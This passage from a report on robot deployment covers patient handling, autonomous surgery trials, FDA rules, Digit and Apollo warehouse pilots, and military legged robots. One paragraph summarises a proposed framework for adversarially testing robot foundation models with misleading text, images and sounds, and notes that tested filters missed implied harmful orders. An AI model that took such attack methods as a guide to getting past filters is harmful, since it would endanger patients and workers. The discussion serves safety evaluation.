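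Even a robot that works may not save time. The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that tried a lifting robot called Hug, and he describes the trial in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Carers soon stopped using the robot because it took too long to wheel between rooms and suited only some residents. The trial covered only one home and one machine, but a laboratory test of lifting strength would not have revealed either problem.

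Turning a patient in bed shows how Liu and Liu's criteria might work. They use patient repositioning as an example themselves, though the details here are illustrative:

- A camera above the bed may not see a drip line caught under the patient's shoulder, so the robot also needs to sense an unexpected pull.
- If the nurse presses stop halfway through the turn, the robot has to hold the patient still without letting go.
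- The robot should be able to lower the patient back to the starting position, even after a software fault.
- Bed rails and a low bed limit the harm if everything else fails.

If the robot fails one of these criteria, Liu and Liu would have the hospital restrict the task, redesign it or refuse permission. They would give people control only where stepping in can change the outcome. A patient who slips from half a metre above a bed lands in about 0.3 seconds, too quickly for a nurse to react, so the hospital needs a sling that holds the patient without relying on the nurse. The nurse can still approve the turn beforehand and stop it if the patient winces.

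Washing involves less height and force but more contact with skin, often over wounds and in places the patient finds embarrassing. A robot could follow its planned path and still leave the patient humiliated, which no force sensor would record. Hospitals would have to ask patients about this directly.

### Surgery and how much of it robots do alone

Surgical robots are common, but surgeons normally direct every movement. They used the da Vinci system, the market leader, in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025.

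Robots have worked more independently on bone for decades. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) describes a 1992 hip replacement in Sacramento as reputedly the world's first robotic operation. The robot milled a cavity in the thigh bone from a plan based on a scan. Bone is stiff enough for such a plan to stay accurate, but soft tissue stretches, bleeds and moves with each breath, so researchers are now trying models that learn from surgeons.

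| Experiment | Tissue | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2022 | A live pig | Keyhole surgery to join sections of intestine | Engineers supplied planning software and tissue markers |
| SRT-H, 2025 | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body | All 17 tasks completed each time | Accounts differ |
| Humanoid robots, 2026 | Live pigs | Two operations | Surgeons controlled the robots |
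| Appendix removal, 2026 | Four live rabbits | Three completed | A surgeon chose each phase and could take over |

In 2026, surgeons used humanoid robots to perform two operations on pigs, one of them a gallbladder removal. The surgeons operated the robots themselves (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*), so the experiment tested teleoperation, not autonomy, although headlines such as ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) credited the robots with the surgeries.

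SRT-H, a learned system from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical, identified ducts and arteries, then clipped and cut them. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* reports that it recovered by itself when it first missed a placement. The experiment covered only the clipping and cutting stages of gallbladder removal, although some reports call it a complete removal.

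Press accounts also disagree about how much people helped. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* refers to "only routine help from humans", while heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* reports that experienced surgeons gave the robot voice instructions. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of about 31%. The researchers varied the starting position and added blood-like dye, but trials on dead organs can't show how a robot copes with breathing or real bleeding. Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* quotes this objection from the Guardian.

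Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits. They trained a model on these recordings and tested it on four others, with two robot arms holding the instruments.

In three rabbits, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it with an electric current without the surgeon operating the instruments. It was in control for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, safety software stopped an arm at the handover before the model could act, and the surgical team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of only about 25%, although the failure came from the arm's controller, not the learned model.

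As well as watching, the surgeon pressed a key to tell the model which phase the operation had reached, because the output of software meant to identify the phase from video matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. In earlier simulations, using software trained on demonstration video to identify the phase cut the share of runs that reached the tissue and closed on it safely from 81% to 25%, so the three successes might easily have been failures without the surgeon.

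Even a very alert surgeon might have taken over too late to prevent harm. The controller let the instruments move at up to 50 millimetres per second, so one could travel 25 millimetres in the half second the surgeon might need to react. Software provided faster protection. It allowed the current only when five conditions were met, including that the cutting instrument's jaws were closed, and it would have stopped the robot if an instrument's shaft had shifted more than 5 millimetres from its entry point. The largest shift under the model's control was 0.84 millimetres, and the only shifts above 5 millimetres that day happened while people were steering the arms.

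Yee and colleagues also found that a standard accuracy score can be misleading. As they let more of the vision model adapt during training, its prediction error on recorded surgery fell slightly, but the share of simulated operations in which the robot pushed dangerously hard against the entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A hospital or regulator that relied on prediction error would have picked the more dangerous version.

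Results on practice materials can also be misleading. In *SurgVIL* (2026), one model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at a needle task on a suturing pad but in only 1 of 20 on pig liver and gallbladder. Doubling the number of robot demonstrations raised its score to 19 on the pad but lowered it to zero on the pig tissue. When demonstrations derived from surgical videos were added instead, the score on pig tissue rose to 10, which is encouraging but still far from good enough for a patient.

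### Which robots are medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a robot as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Surgical robots and powered patient lifts qualify. A robot that carries linen does not, even in a hospital, and one that only delivers sealed medicines usually doesn't either. Pharmacy machines are harder to classify. The FDA treats some that mix intravenous drugs as devices, but a robot that moves packets between shelves is closer to a warehouse robot.

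A new task can change a general-purpose robot's regulatory category even if its hardware stays the same. The Safety Mag reports that delivery robots may one day take patients' vital signs, which would probably make them medical devices. The FDA looks mainly at the maker's intended use, so a humanoid sold for carrying supplies may fall outside medical device law even if a busy ward starts using it to steady patients on their way to the toilet. The hospital should treat steadying patients as a new task with its own gate, regardless of how the robot is labelled.

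If a robot isn't a medical device, the FDA doesn't review it before sale, and neither the maker nor the hospital has to report injuries under device law. The EU also uses the maker's intended purpose to decide whether a robot is a medical device. From August 2028, its AI Act will classify AI medical devices that need outside assessment as high-risk.

### From first patients to sale in the United States

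Suppose a company develops a robot that decides for itself how to turn patients in bed. After laboratory tests, the company wants to try the robot on people. If the trial could seriously harm them, the company needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA, which is permission to test a device that isn't yet on the market. An ethics board must also approve the trial.

The company might begin with an early feasibility study, usually on fewer than ten patients at first, while it can still change the design. Staff would look for obvious problems, such as a gripper that bruises thin skin. Even if none of ten patients were seriously injured, the true injury rate could be as high as about 26%, so the study could only justify a larger study.

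The next step is a pivotal study, which has to provide the main evidence that the finished device is safe and works for its stated purpose. The company sets the measures of success and the number of patients beforehand. If it retrains the model during the study, it has to show that the earlier results still apply.

The company then applies to sell the robot. The highest-risk devices need FDA approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. Many medium-risk devices need only clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. The da Vinci system entered the US market this way in 2000. A robot that chooses its own movements would probably raise new safety questions that rule out clearance, but if it posed only medium risk, it could use a third route, called De Novo.

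A maker can release some later updates without another application if the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan that covers them. In the plan, the maker describes what it will change, how it will test the change and what the risks are. Metavert's *AI Safety in Healthcare* mentions FDA guidance on these plans from August 2025. For systems retrained monthly, this kind of check is better than a full review of every update or no review at all.

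It works less well if another company supplies the robot's foundation model. An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 notes that the supplier, not the device maker, may decide to change such a model (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA asked whether suppliers should be able to give it confidential information about their models for its reviews. Device makers would still have to prove their own products safe. The agency also asked whether systems that offer fewer chances for human review need extra oversight, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

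Once the robot is on sale, the maker must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the FDA will not learn of many near misses unless staff report them voluntarily.

The FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026. It covers topics such as delays in the controls, the accuracy of instrument movements, cybersecurity and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups have since asked the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*.

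The draft doesn't cover autonomous robots or those that surgeons control from outside the operating theatre, although the FDA says parts of it may be relevant to them. Device law still applies to these machines, but their makers have no specific guidance on what evidence to collect. The FDA scheduled a workshop on them for 2 and 3 December 2026, and surgical robots are among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Medmarc reports government grants of up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that would treat strokes.

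### The IDEAL stages

Surgeons have their own model of phased deployment, called IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study), which a group of surgeons and researchers set out in *The Lancet* in 2009. A later version added a stage 0 for work before the first patient. The model matches the US route only approximately.

| IDEAL stage | What researchers want to learn | Nearest US step |
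|---|---|---|
| 0. Preclinical | Whether the device works in the laboratory and in animals | Tests before a clinical trial |
| 1. Idea | Whether the procedure is possible in the first few patients | Early feasibility study |
| 2a. Development | How to improve the technique, with every change reported | Early feasibility study |
| 2b. Exploration | Whether more surgeons can learn it, and which patients benefit | Larger feasibility study |
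| 3. Assessment | Whether it is better than current treatment | Pivotal study |
| 4. Long-term study | Which harms are rare or appear late | Monitoring after sale |

The rabbit experiment belongs in stage 0 of IDEAL. IDEAL is voluntary, but it covers two things that device law can miss. It treats the surgeon's learning as part of the evidence, which matters for autonomous robots because a surgeon has to learn when to take over. Its Assessment stage also favours a randomised comparison with current treatment. A company can sometimes sell a device without that comparison, which leaves hospitals unsure whether the robot is better than their own surgeons.

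### Six gates for autonomous healthcare robots

*Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots*, a 2026 Perspective article in *npj Health Systems*, proposes a framework of six gates for robots that work more independently, with safety checks throughout a robot's life. The article starts from the point that a software flaw or cyberattack can physically injure someone when a foundation model controls a robot. Nandi (2026) summarises the framework in *Six Safety Gates for the Next AI-Powered Healthcare Robots*.

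The proposal requires encryption, login checks, access limits and activity logs. Testers should also try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sounds. Filters should cover every type of input the robot receives and assess the meaning of instructions, because a list of banned words is easy to get around. The proposal also includes runtime assurance, which means checking the robot's behaviour while it works and restricting or stopping the robot when it becomes unsafe.

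Nandi proposes the framework but reports no trial of it. Robots with substantial independent clinical roles are not yet in routine use, so there would be few places to try it. Some of the advice will be hard to follow because the filters that Karne and Balaji tested missed nearly all orders that only implied harm. A hospital could start with a delivery robot, run the attacks on it and record how many known faults the checks find.

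### Consent and patients who cannot move away

A clear notice is probably enough for a linen robot that keeps its distance in a corridor, since hospitals don't ask visitors to consent to every cart. A notice isn't enough for a robot that enters a patient's room, because a patient in bed can't choose another route. Staff should ask the patient first and be able to send a person instead. If the robot will touch the patient, staff should also explain what it does by itself, who is watching it and how little experience there may be with similar patients.

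Patients also need a real option to refuse a robot. A patient who can choose between a robot now and a nurse in three hours may accept the robot without wanting it. Surgical patients can't change their minds under anaesthetic, so the surgeon should agree with them beforehand which steps the robot may perform alone.

Many patients, such as those who are sedated, very confused or newborn, can't give or withdraw consent. In a US trial, a legally authorised representative can usually consent for an adult who cannot, but the patient can still object by pulling away or crying out. Staff should treat these objections as a reason to stop, even if the representative has consented.

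These patients are also harder to protect. Cooperative safety relies partly on people stepping aside, and a person on a ventilator can't move away or call for help. Common limits on contact between robots and workers come from tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, but an 85-year-old's skin may tear at a force a warehouse worker would barely notice.

The safest order is to start with volunteers who can speak and move, then include patients who can't in a separate stage, with lower force limits and a carer who has no other duties at the time. Excluding these patients permanently would be unfair, because people who can't turn over by themselves may have the most to gain from a robot that turns them safely.

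### Staff shortages and the case for speed

The best argument for faster rollout is that staff shortages already harm patients. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* links inadequate staffing to missed care, and missed care to longer hospital stays and more deaths. It also cites research in which nurses were receptive to robots that would reduce their workload. Demand for care will grow, since the Stanford Emerging Technology Review projects that a fifth of Americans will be over 65 by 2030.

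On this view, when nobody would otherwise come, a robot should be compared with no care rather than with an attentive nurse. A patient whom nobody turns can develop pressure sores, so even a slow and clumsy robot might be an improvement. Hiring more people would be better, but a hospital can't if there is nobody to hire.

The argument depends on robots freeing up time, and the TUG study shows that they can move work onto nurses instead. A short-staffed ward is also a poor place to supervise a new machine, because a nurse looking after twelve patients is unlikely to notice a robot pulling on a drip line. The danger grows if managers cut posts as soon as the robots arrive, because the hospital then loses the people who could take over when the robots stop.

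Staff shortages therefore justify faster rollout mainly for errands, where mistakes are usually easy to fix and the time saved is easy to measure. For lifting and washing patients, a hospital should add staff during the pilot and count missed care as well as injuries. The shortage is a reason to buy more robots only if patients get turned more often and nurses get more time with them.

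## Logistics: from fenced warehouse pilots to shared floors

General-purpose robots are easier to introduce in warehouses than in hospitals because managers can keep people away from the machines. Agility Robotics' two-legged robot Digit has one of the longest public records of warehouse work among these robots. GXO, which runs warehouses for other businesses, has used it in Flowery Branch, Georgia, since late 2023. Digit has worked behind barriers throughout, so its record is much better evidence of how it handles bins than of how safe it is near people.

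### Digit at GXO, from 2023 to 2027

The pilot took place in a warehouse that GXO runs for the clothing company Spanx. Digit lifted totes (reusable plastic bins) off small mobile robots and put them on a conveyor. GXO (2023) announced that success in this first phase would lead to pilots in a wider variety of roles in 2024. The announcement didn't define success or mention falls, dropped totes or barriers.

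Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that every humanoid the company has deployed in the field works in a workcell, an area with physical barriers that keep employees out while the robot could hurt them. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes the barriers as about waist high. A wall of that height keeps people out, but a taller robot could topple over it, so the distance between the robot and the wall also matters.

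Agility Robotics also describes how its stop systems changed. The third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it had communication problems, so the safety device created a new hazard. They later put a safety controller on the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to rest before cutting the power. The account is unusually frank about a design problem, but it includes no count of falls and too few dates for a buyer to match the changes to the stages at GXO.

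In June 2024 GXO and Agility signed a multi-year contract under which GXO pays for the robots as a service. Agility Robotics (2024) called it the industry's first formal commercial deployment of humanoids. Digit did much the same task as in the pilot, and Agility's fleet software coordinated the work. The announcement described Digit as "designed to work safely in human spaces", but Automated Warehouse's *Digit humanoid from Agility Robotics gets its first official gig* reported that the robot was not working with or near people at the site. GXO spoke of a "small fleet" without giving its size, and neither company released failure data from the pilot.

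In November 2025, Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reported that the robot had passed that total at Flowery Branch. By then, Digit was also stacking totes on the floor. Agility wrote that long-term deployments were "actively proving the viability of safe human-robot teaming", but a robot separated from workers by a wall can't demonstrate this. The announcement didn't include Digit's work rate or the number of falls, stops or interventions.

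The total is modest for the time it took. About 73 weeks passed between the contract and the announcement, so if the robots worked five days a week, they moved around 270 totes a day. Agility's slides from October 2026 list three robots at GXO, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an analysis written for investors. If there were three robots throughout, each would have moved about 90 totes a day, which takes an hour and a half at one tote a minute. The fleet may have started smaller or worked in short sessions. GXO was still giving the total as more than 100,000 in October 2026, eleven months after the announcement, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much Digit did in that time.

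Nexithon Technologies also reports that Agility claims about 98% accuracy "while on-task" at GXO. If that means 2% of totes go wrong, the robots mishandle five or six totes a day at the site, and a person may have to enter the workcell for some of them. "While on-task" also seems to exclude time when the robot isn't working. Neither company publishes totes per robot per hour, uptime or the share of tasks that need a person.

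Agility's other headline figure is 65,000 operating hours. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) points out that this covers all the company's customer work, not just GXO. Even if no Digit has seriously injured anyone in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 46 serious injuries per million hours. That limit applies only to robots in workcells.

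In his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (Shelton, 2026), Agility's co-founder Damion Shelton told US senators that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". He also argued that starting in controlled workplaces is the fastest responsible route to wider use. Agility has taken this route at GXO, but it hasn't yet published such data.

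GXO plans to use Digit at two more warehouses, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, from early 2027. The robots will help fill online orders and move materials. EconoTimes reports that the sites will start with the current model, Digit 4, and switch to Digit 5 at an unspecified date after it goes on sale. The companies haven't disclosed how many robots they will use. Digit 4 needs a barrier, so the first months should show how well the Georgia results carry over to other buildings. Switching to Digit 5 is a much bigger step, because Agility designed it to work without a barrier.

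### GXO's agreement with Apptronik

GXO is also testing Apollo, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik. It planned to start in a laboratory and then move to a US distribution centre "once ready" (GXO, 2024). Nexithon Technologies reports that the two companies have since evaluated Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's test site, and that Apollo completed a US pilot in 2026. In tests that included kitting (gathering items into a set), Apollo reached 96% of the human baseline, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026).

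In November 2026, GXO and Apptronik signed a letter of intent for a much larger rollout. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) gives the terms, which set a series of conditions that must be met in turn for the rollout to proceed.

| Stage | Planned timing | Condition | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in working warehouses | From 2027 | The companies assess each use against agreed measures of productivity, safety and operations | Number of robots, trial hours and barriers |
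| First deployment, in North America | Late 2027 | The trials confirm the safety, security and technical requirements | Thresholds, and who decides whether Apollo has met them |
| Global rollout of up to 1,000 robots | Over four years | Deployments succeed and meet the agreed measures | Steps in fleet size, and what would send Apollo back a stage |

This structure is sensible, since GXO doesn't have to treat Apollo as ready for packing just because it can move totes. "Up to" 1,000 robots could also turn out to be very few.

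However, a public commitment to measures does not necessarily include public thresholds. A safety measure might be the number of falls, and its threshold no more than one fall per 2,000 working hours. If only the measure is public, the companies could accept one fall per 200 hours and still announce that Apollo had met its safety targets. They could also relax a private threshold after seeing the results.

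The companies have some good reasons to keep their targets and thresholds private. Published productivity targets would help competitors estimate GXO's costs, and a threshold set before anyone has much experience may turn out to be a poor choice. These reasons apply less to safety. GXO could publish its limits on injuries, falls and failed stops while keeping its targets for totes per hour secret.

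The schedule also limits what the trials can prove. If 20 Apollos each work 1,500 hours in 2027 without a serious injury, the upper limit on the serious injury rate would be 100 per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots working two shifts would run for about 4 million hours a year, so at that limit there could be as many as 400 serious injuries a year. The true number would probably be far lower, but to find out, GXO would need to expand from 20 robots to 1,000 in several steps.

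### Leaving the workcell

Fenced workcells limit how many robots a warehouse can hold. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a customer can't put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If he means feet, 150 enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres). The walls also rule out many jobs that made a human-shaped robot attractive, such as fetching something from an aisle where people are working.

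Amazon's experience suggests that cooperative safety matters to customers. Agility uses that term for a robot that can share a space with people at a safe distance without a barrier, though a worker still can't necessarily take a tote from the robot's hands while it moves. When GeekWire asked whether Amazon was an active customer, Agility replied that Amazon had completed several pilots and that Agility looked forward to working with Amazon again after the launch of its next robot, the first with cooperative safety.

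A wall protects people even when the robot's software fails. Without a wall, the robot has to detect each person, stop before reaching them, and avoid falling on anyone. The distance at which it must begin to react is the easiest part to calculate.

### How much space a walking robot needs

For industrial robots that stop as people approach, safety engineers use a formula from ISO's technical guidance. In slightly simplified form, the minimum separation is

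*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed and *v*ᵣ is the robot's. *T*ᵣ is the time the robot takes to detect the person and start braking, *T*ₛ is the time it then takes to stop, and *B* is the distance it covers while braking. *C* allows for an arm stretched out ahead of the detected body, and *Z* is the error in locating the person and the robot.

The example below assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, as safety standards normally do. The other values are illustrative and are not Digit's specifications.

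| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot | 1.6 × (0.2 + 1.0) | 1.92 |
| Robot moves before braking | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Robot brakes steadily to rest | ½ × 1.0 × 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Outstretched arm | Fixed allowance | 0.85 |
| Sensor error | Fixed allowance | 0.20 |
| Total | | 3.67 |

More than half the distance comes from the person's movement, so the distance depends heavily on the robot's response time. Each extra tenth of a second before the robot brakes adds 26 centimetres.

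A humanoid can fall after it stops moving, and the formula does not account for this. Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If it fell at full length towards someone, its head would land about 1.8 metres from its feet, which raises the separation in the example to about 5.5 metres. Its hands can work at a height of 2.2 metres, so a fall with its arms up could reach further.

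A robot releases far more energy when it falls than when it walks into someone. A 129-kilogram robot walking at 1 metre per second has about 65 joules of kinetic energy. If it falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres, it releases about 1,100 joules, roughly 18 times as much. The Digit that GXO tested in 2023 weighed 140 pounds (about 64 kilograms), so a similar fall would have released about half as much energy.

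Slowing the robot reduces the basic separation but not the extra distance needed in case it falls over. At 0.3 metres per second, with the same braking force, it stops in 0.3 seconds and the basic separation shrinks from 3.67 to about 2 metres. Adding the robot's height to allow for a fall still brings the total to almost 3.8 metres.

The robot could instead sit down when someone approaches, which would remove most of the danger of falling once it is seated. If stopping and sitting took three seconds in total, a person could walk more than 5 metres in that time, and the separation needed would be nearly 7 metres. A robot that sat down whenever someone came that close would spend much of a busy shift sitting.

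Few warehouse aisles offer so much room. A worker can also step out from behind a shelf 2 metres away and be inside the safe distance before the robot's cameras could detect them. Brady (2026), in *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*, reports that GXO is working with both wheeled and two-legged humanoids. A wheeled robot with a broad, heavy base needs much less allowance for falling, so it looks like the better candidate for a shared floor unless the job needs legs.

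### Digit 5 and the safety systems around it

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. The robot uses new sensors and AI software to detect people nearby, and stops or sits to avoid collisions. It uses sounds and lights or other visual signals to warn people when it is about to move. It can carry 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms), up from 35, and runs for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled machines.

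Agility is also working with the safety company FORT Robotics on a handheld stop control and on systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide, as Koetsier (2026) describes in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*.

NVIDIA, whose computer runs Digit 5's software for detecting people, has published a design for a similar external system. Cameras around the building track each person and vehicle, including those hidden from a robot by shelves. One program combines the views and discards reports that arrive too late. Another checks for blocked cameras, failing connections and unfamiliar conditions such as dim light. A separate safety chip then decides whether to stop or slow the robot.

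The same system can also switch off a machine's onboard safety functions. In NVIDIA's example, an autonomous forklift keeps stopping inside a trailer because it detects the walls as obstacles. When the cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's safety functions so that it can work at full speed. It restores them if someone enters or the cameras become unreliable. This could save a lot of time, but a worker the cameras miss would have less protection than before. A cautious buyer of a walking robot would start by letting the external system trigger extra stops but not switch off the robot's own safety functions.

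Certification is still under way. NVIDIA describes an inspection of Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity at its own laboratory, followed by final certification from an outside body. The laboratory is accredited, but it checks products that use NVIDIA's own technology, so the outside certificate matters more. As of early December 2026, Agility had not publicly announced an outside certificate for Digit 5. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that an earlier Digit passed a field inspection by an OSHA-recognised laboratory at an e-commerce customer's warehouse, but that doesn't show that a new model can work without walls around it. The ISO standard for balancing robots is also unfinished.

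Agility's chief executive once aimed for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*, but the company now plans early access in the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of the year. A delay for safety work would be welcome, but the sales plan looks rushed. Agility had built about ten Digit 5s by November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies. In its stock-market filing, the company projects around 800 in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030, as Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*.

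Before it removes any walls, GXO could run Digit 5 inside a workcell and record whether the robot detects each person who walks past outside. If 300 people pass each day, ten days without a miss would put the upper limit on the miss rate at one per 1,000 passes. At that rate, the robot could still miss someone every three or four days on a shared floor with the same traffic. To show a rate below one miss a year, GXO would need about 330,000 passes without a miss, which would take three years at one site or about four months at ten. People outside a wall also behave differently from people reaching around a robot, so GXO would still have to stage crossings with dummies.

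### Injuries in warehouses that already have robots

Amazon's warehouses provide the best-known evidence on how earlier robots affect workers. Most of the robots there are low machines that carry shelves of goods through areas where people don't normally walk, bringing them to workers at fixed stations. This separation leaves little chance of a collision, so any effect on injuries comes largely from how the robots change the work.

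The investigative news organisation Reveal obtained Amazon's internal safety records and reported in 2020 that, from 2016 to 2019, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher in warehouses with robots than in those without. It counted injuries as serious if they led to days off or restricted duties. Reveal linked the difference to the pace of work, because workers who no longer walked between shelves had to pick as many as 400 items an hour, up from about 100.

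Amazon reports the opposite, saying that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries than its other sites and 18% fewer injuries that caused workers to miss work. These figures cover a different period, and Amazon may have improved its workstations in between. Neither comparison shows how much of the difference the robots caused, since sites with robots also differ in age, size and the goods they handle.

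*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, helps explain the conflict. It compared Amazon warehouses using injury records that employers file with the US government. Robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more of the less severe kind. This fits a job with less walking and heavy lifting but more fast, repeated movement. A researcher could therefore find that robots made warehouses safer or more dangerous, depending on which injuries they counted.

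Evidence from factories is more favourable. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues found that US areas with greater exposure to industrial robots had fewer workplace injuries. But much of that benefit probably came from robots taking over dangerous jobs such as welding, so it may not apply to warehouses where people have to keep pace with robots.

Digit could reduce strain by lifting totes that people would otherwise lift, but it could also cause strain by feeding a conveyor faster than the person at the other end can comfortably unload it. If GXO counted only collisions when deciding whether to expand the deployment, it would miss this harm. It should record strains among everyone whose work depends on the robot's pace, and compare the numbers with those from the same site before the rollout and from a similar site without humanoids.

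### Whether the robots pay

GXO has been cautious about returns despite the size of its plans. Nexithon Technologies reports that GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the company had not yet achieved a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. 商傳媒 reports that he told an earnings call there was no clear return so far. These comments are credible because they don't help GXO promote the project.

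At Agility's prices, the return on a robot depends on long working hours. Crowe reports that a Digit 5 will cost about $8,500 a month as a service, or $102,000 a year, plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Excluding the fee, the robot costs $51 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year, and $17 an hour if it works 20 hours a day for 300 days.

A robot costs more per productive hour on a shared floor because it has to stop for people. If passing workers stop it 40 times an hour for 30 seconds each, it loses a third of its time, and the cost of each productive hour rises from $17 to $25.50. The buyer can recover some of that by clearing people from the robot's route or by shortening the separation distance. A warehouse manager under pressure to show a return shouldn't be able to change the separation distance alone.

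### What a buyer's gates will catch

GXO has strong reasons to stop a robot that doesn't work. A stalled Digit can hold up a conveyor and delay a client's orders, and an injury to a worker can lead to compensation claims, an investigation and bad publicity. GXO also has bargaining power because, as Brady reports, it is running pilots with five humanoid makers, so it can drop one that misses its targets without giving up on humanoids.

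Labour shortages, however, encourage companies to deploy robots. Kelleher told Brady that warehouse staff turnover is 25% and that the company can't find enough workers. High turnover also makes a shared floor harder to manage. If a quarter of a site's 400 workers leave each year and GXO replaces them, about 100 new workers a year have to learn where the robot might fall and how to stop it.

Some buyers have a financial reason to approve a rollout. Agility's order for 1,000 Digit 5s, worth more than $300 million, comes from a single customer with ties to the company, according to Nexithon Technologies. The order depends on milestones and specifications, which is a useful safeguard. But it also includes warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) that vest as the robots go into service, so the customer gains from deploying the robots apart from the work they do.

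Of all safety incidents, buyers have the least incentive to record and share near misses. If Digit stops 20 centimetres from someone's foot, the shift continues and nobody files a claim. Recording the event takes time, may slow the rollout and could help a future claimant show that managers knew of the danger. Sharing the record with other warehouses helps competitors avoid a mistake that GXO discovered at its own expense.

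GXO is nevertheless well placed to share this information, because it pilots several makes of robot and can see failures that no single maker would. It could publish the combined number of falls, failed stops and interventions, along with working hours, without naming the makers or revealing how many totes their robots moved. A small warehouse considering its first humanoid would then know roughly how often such machines fall, which it can't learn from a total of 100,000 totes moved.

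## Defence: testing, authorisation and human judgement over force

Armed forces want robots for some of the same work as hospitals and warehouses, such as moving supplies, but also for using force. A supply robot that fails may leave a unit short of water, while an armed robot can kill the wrong person even when it works as its makers intended. Both also face opponents who are trying to make them fail, unlike the robots at GXO's site in Georgia.

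### Work that involves no force

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists resupply, casualty evacuation, bomb disposal, surveillance and armed strikes among the military uses of robots. Bomb disposal is the best established. A specialist teleoperates the robot from a safe distance, so if something goes wrong, the army usually loses a machine instead of a person. Using robots to inspect tunnels or damaged bridges keeps people out of danger in the same way.

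The case for early use is stronger in defence than in civilian life, because the alternative is often to expose a soldier to fire. In November 2025, Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion reported that a remotely driven armoured vehicle called Maul had rescued a wounded soldier who had been stranded behind Russian positions for 33 days. Six earlier attempts had failed. The seventh took about six hours, and the vehicle drove part of the way on a damaged wheel. A civilian ambulance service would reject a method that failed six times out of seven, but this soldier had no better option.

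### Humanoid and legged robots in military trials

Armed forces have tested legged robots, mostly four-legged ones, for more than a decade. The table draws on military announcements and on reports by the BBC, Military.com, Chinese state television and TIME.

| Robot | Who tried it | Task | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS3, a pack carrier | US Marines, 2014 | Carrying loads of up to 400 pounds (about 180 kilograms) | Too loud, so the Marines shelved it |
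| Spot | French officer cadets, 2021 | Scouting ahead in combat training | Useful for scouting, but its battery ran out in one exercise |
| Vision 60 | US Air Force in Florida, from 2020 | Patrolling a base | In use, without published failure rates |
| Vision 60 with a rifle | US Army in Saudi Arabia, 2024 | Countering drones | None |
| Robot dog with a rifle | Chinese forces in Cambodia, 2024 | Exercise with infantry | Television footage only |
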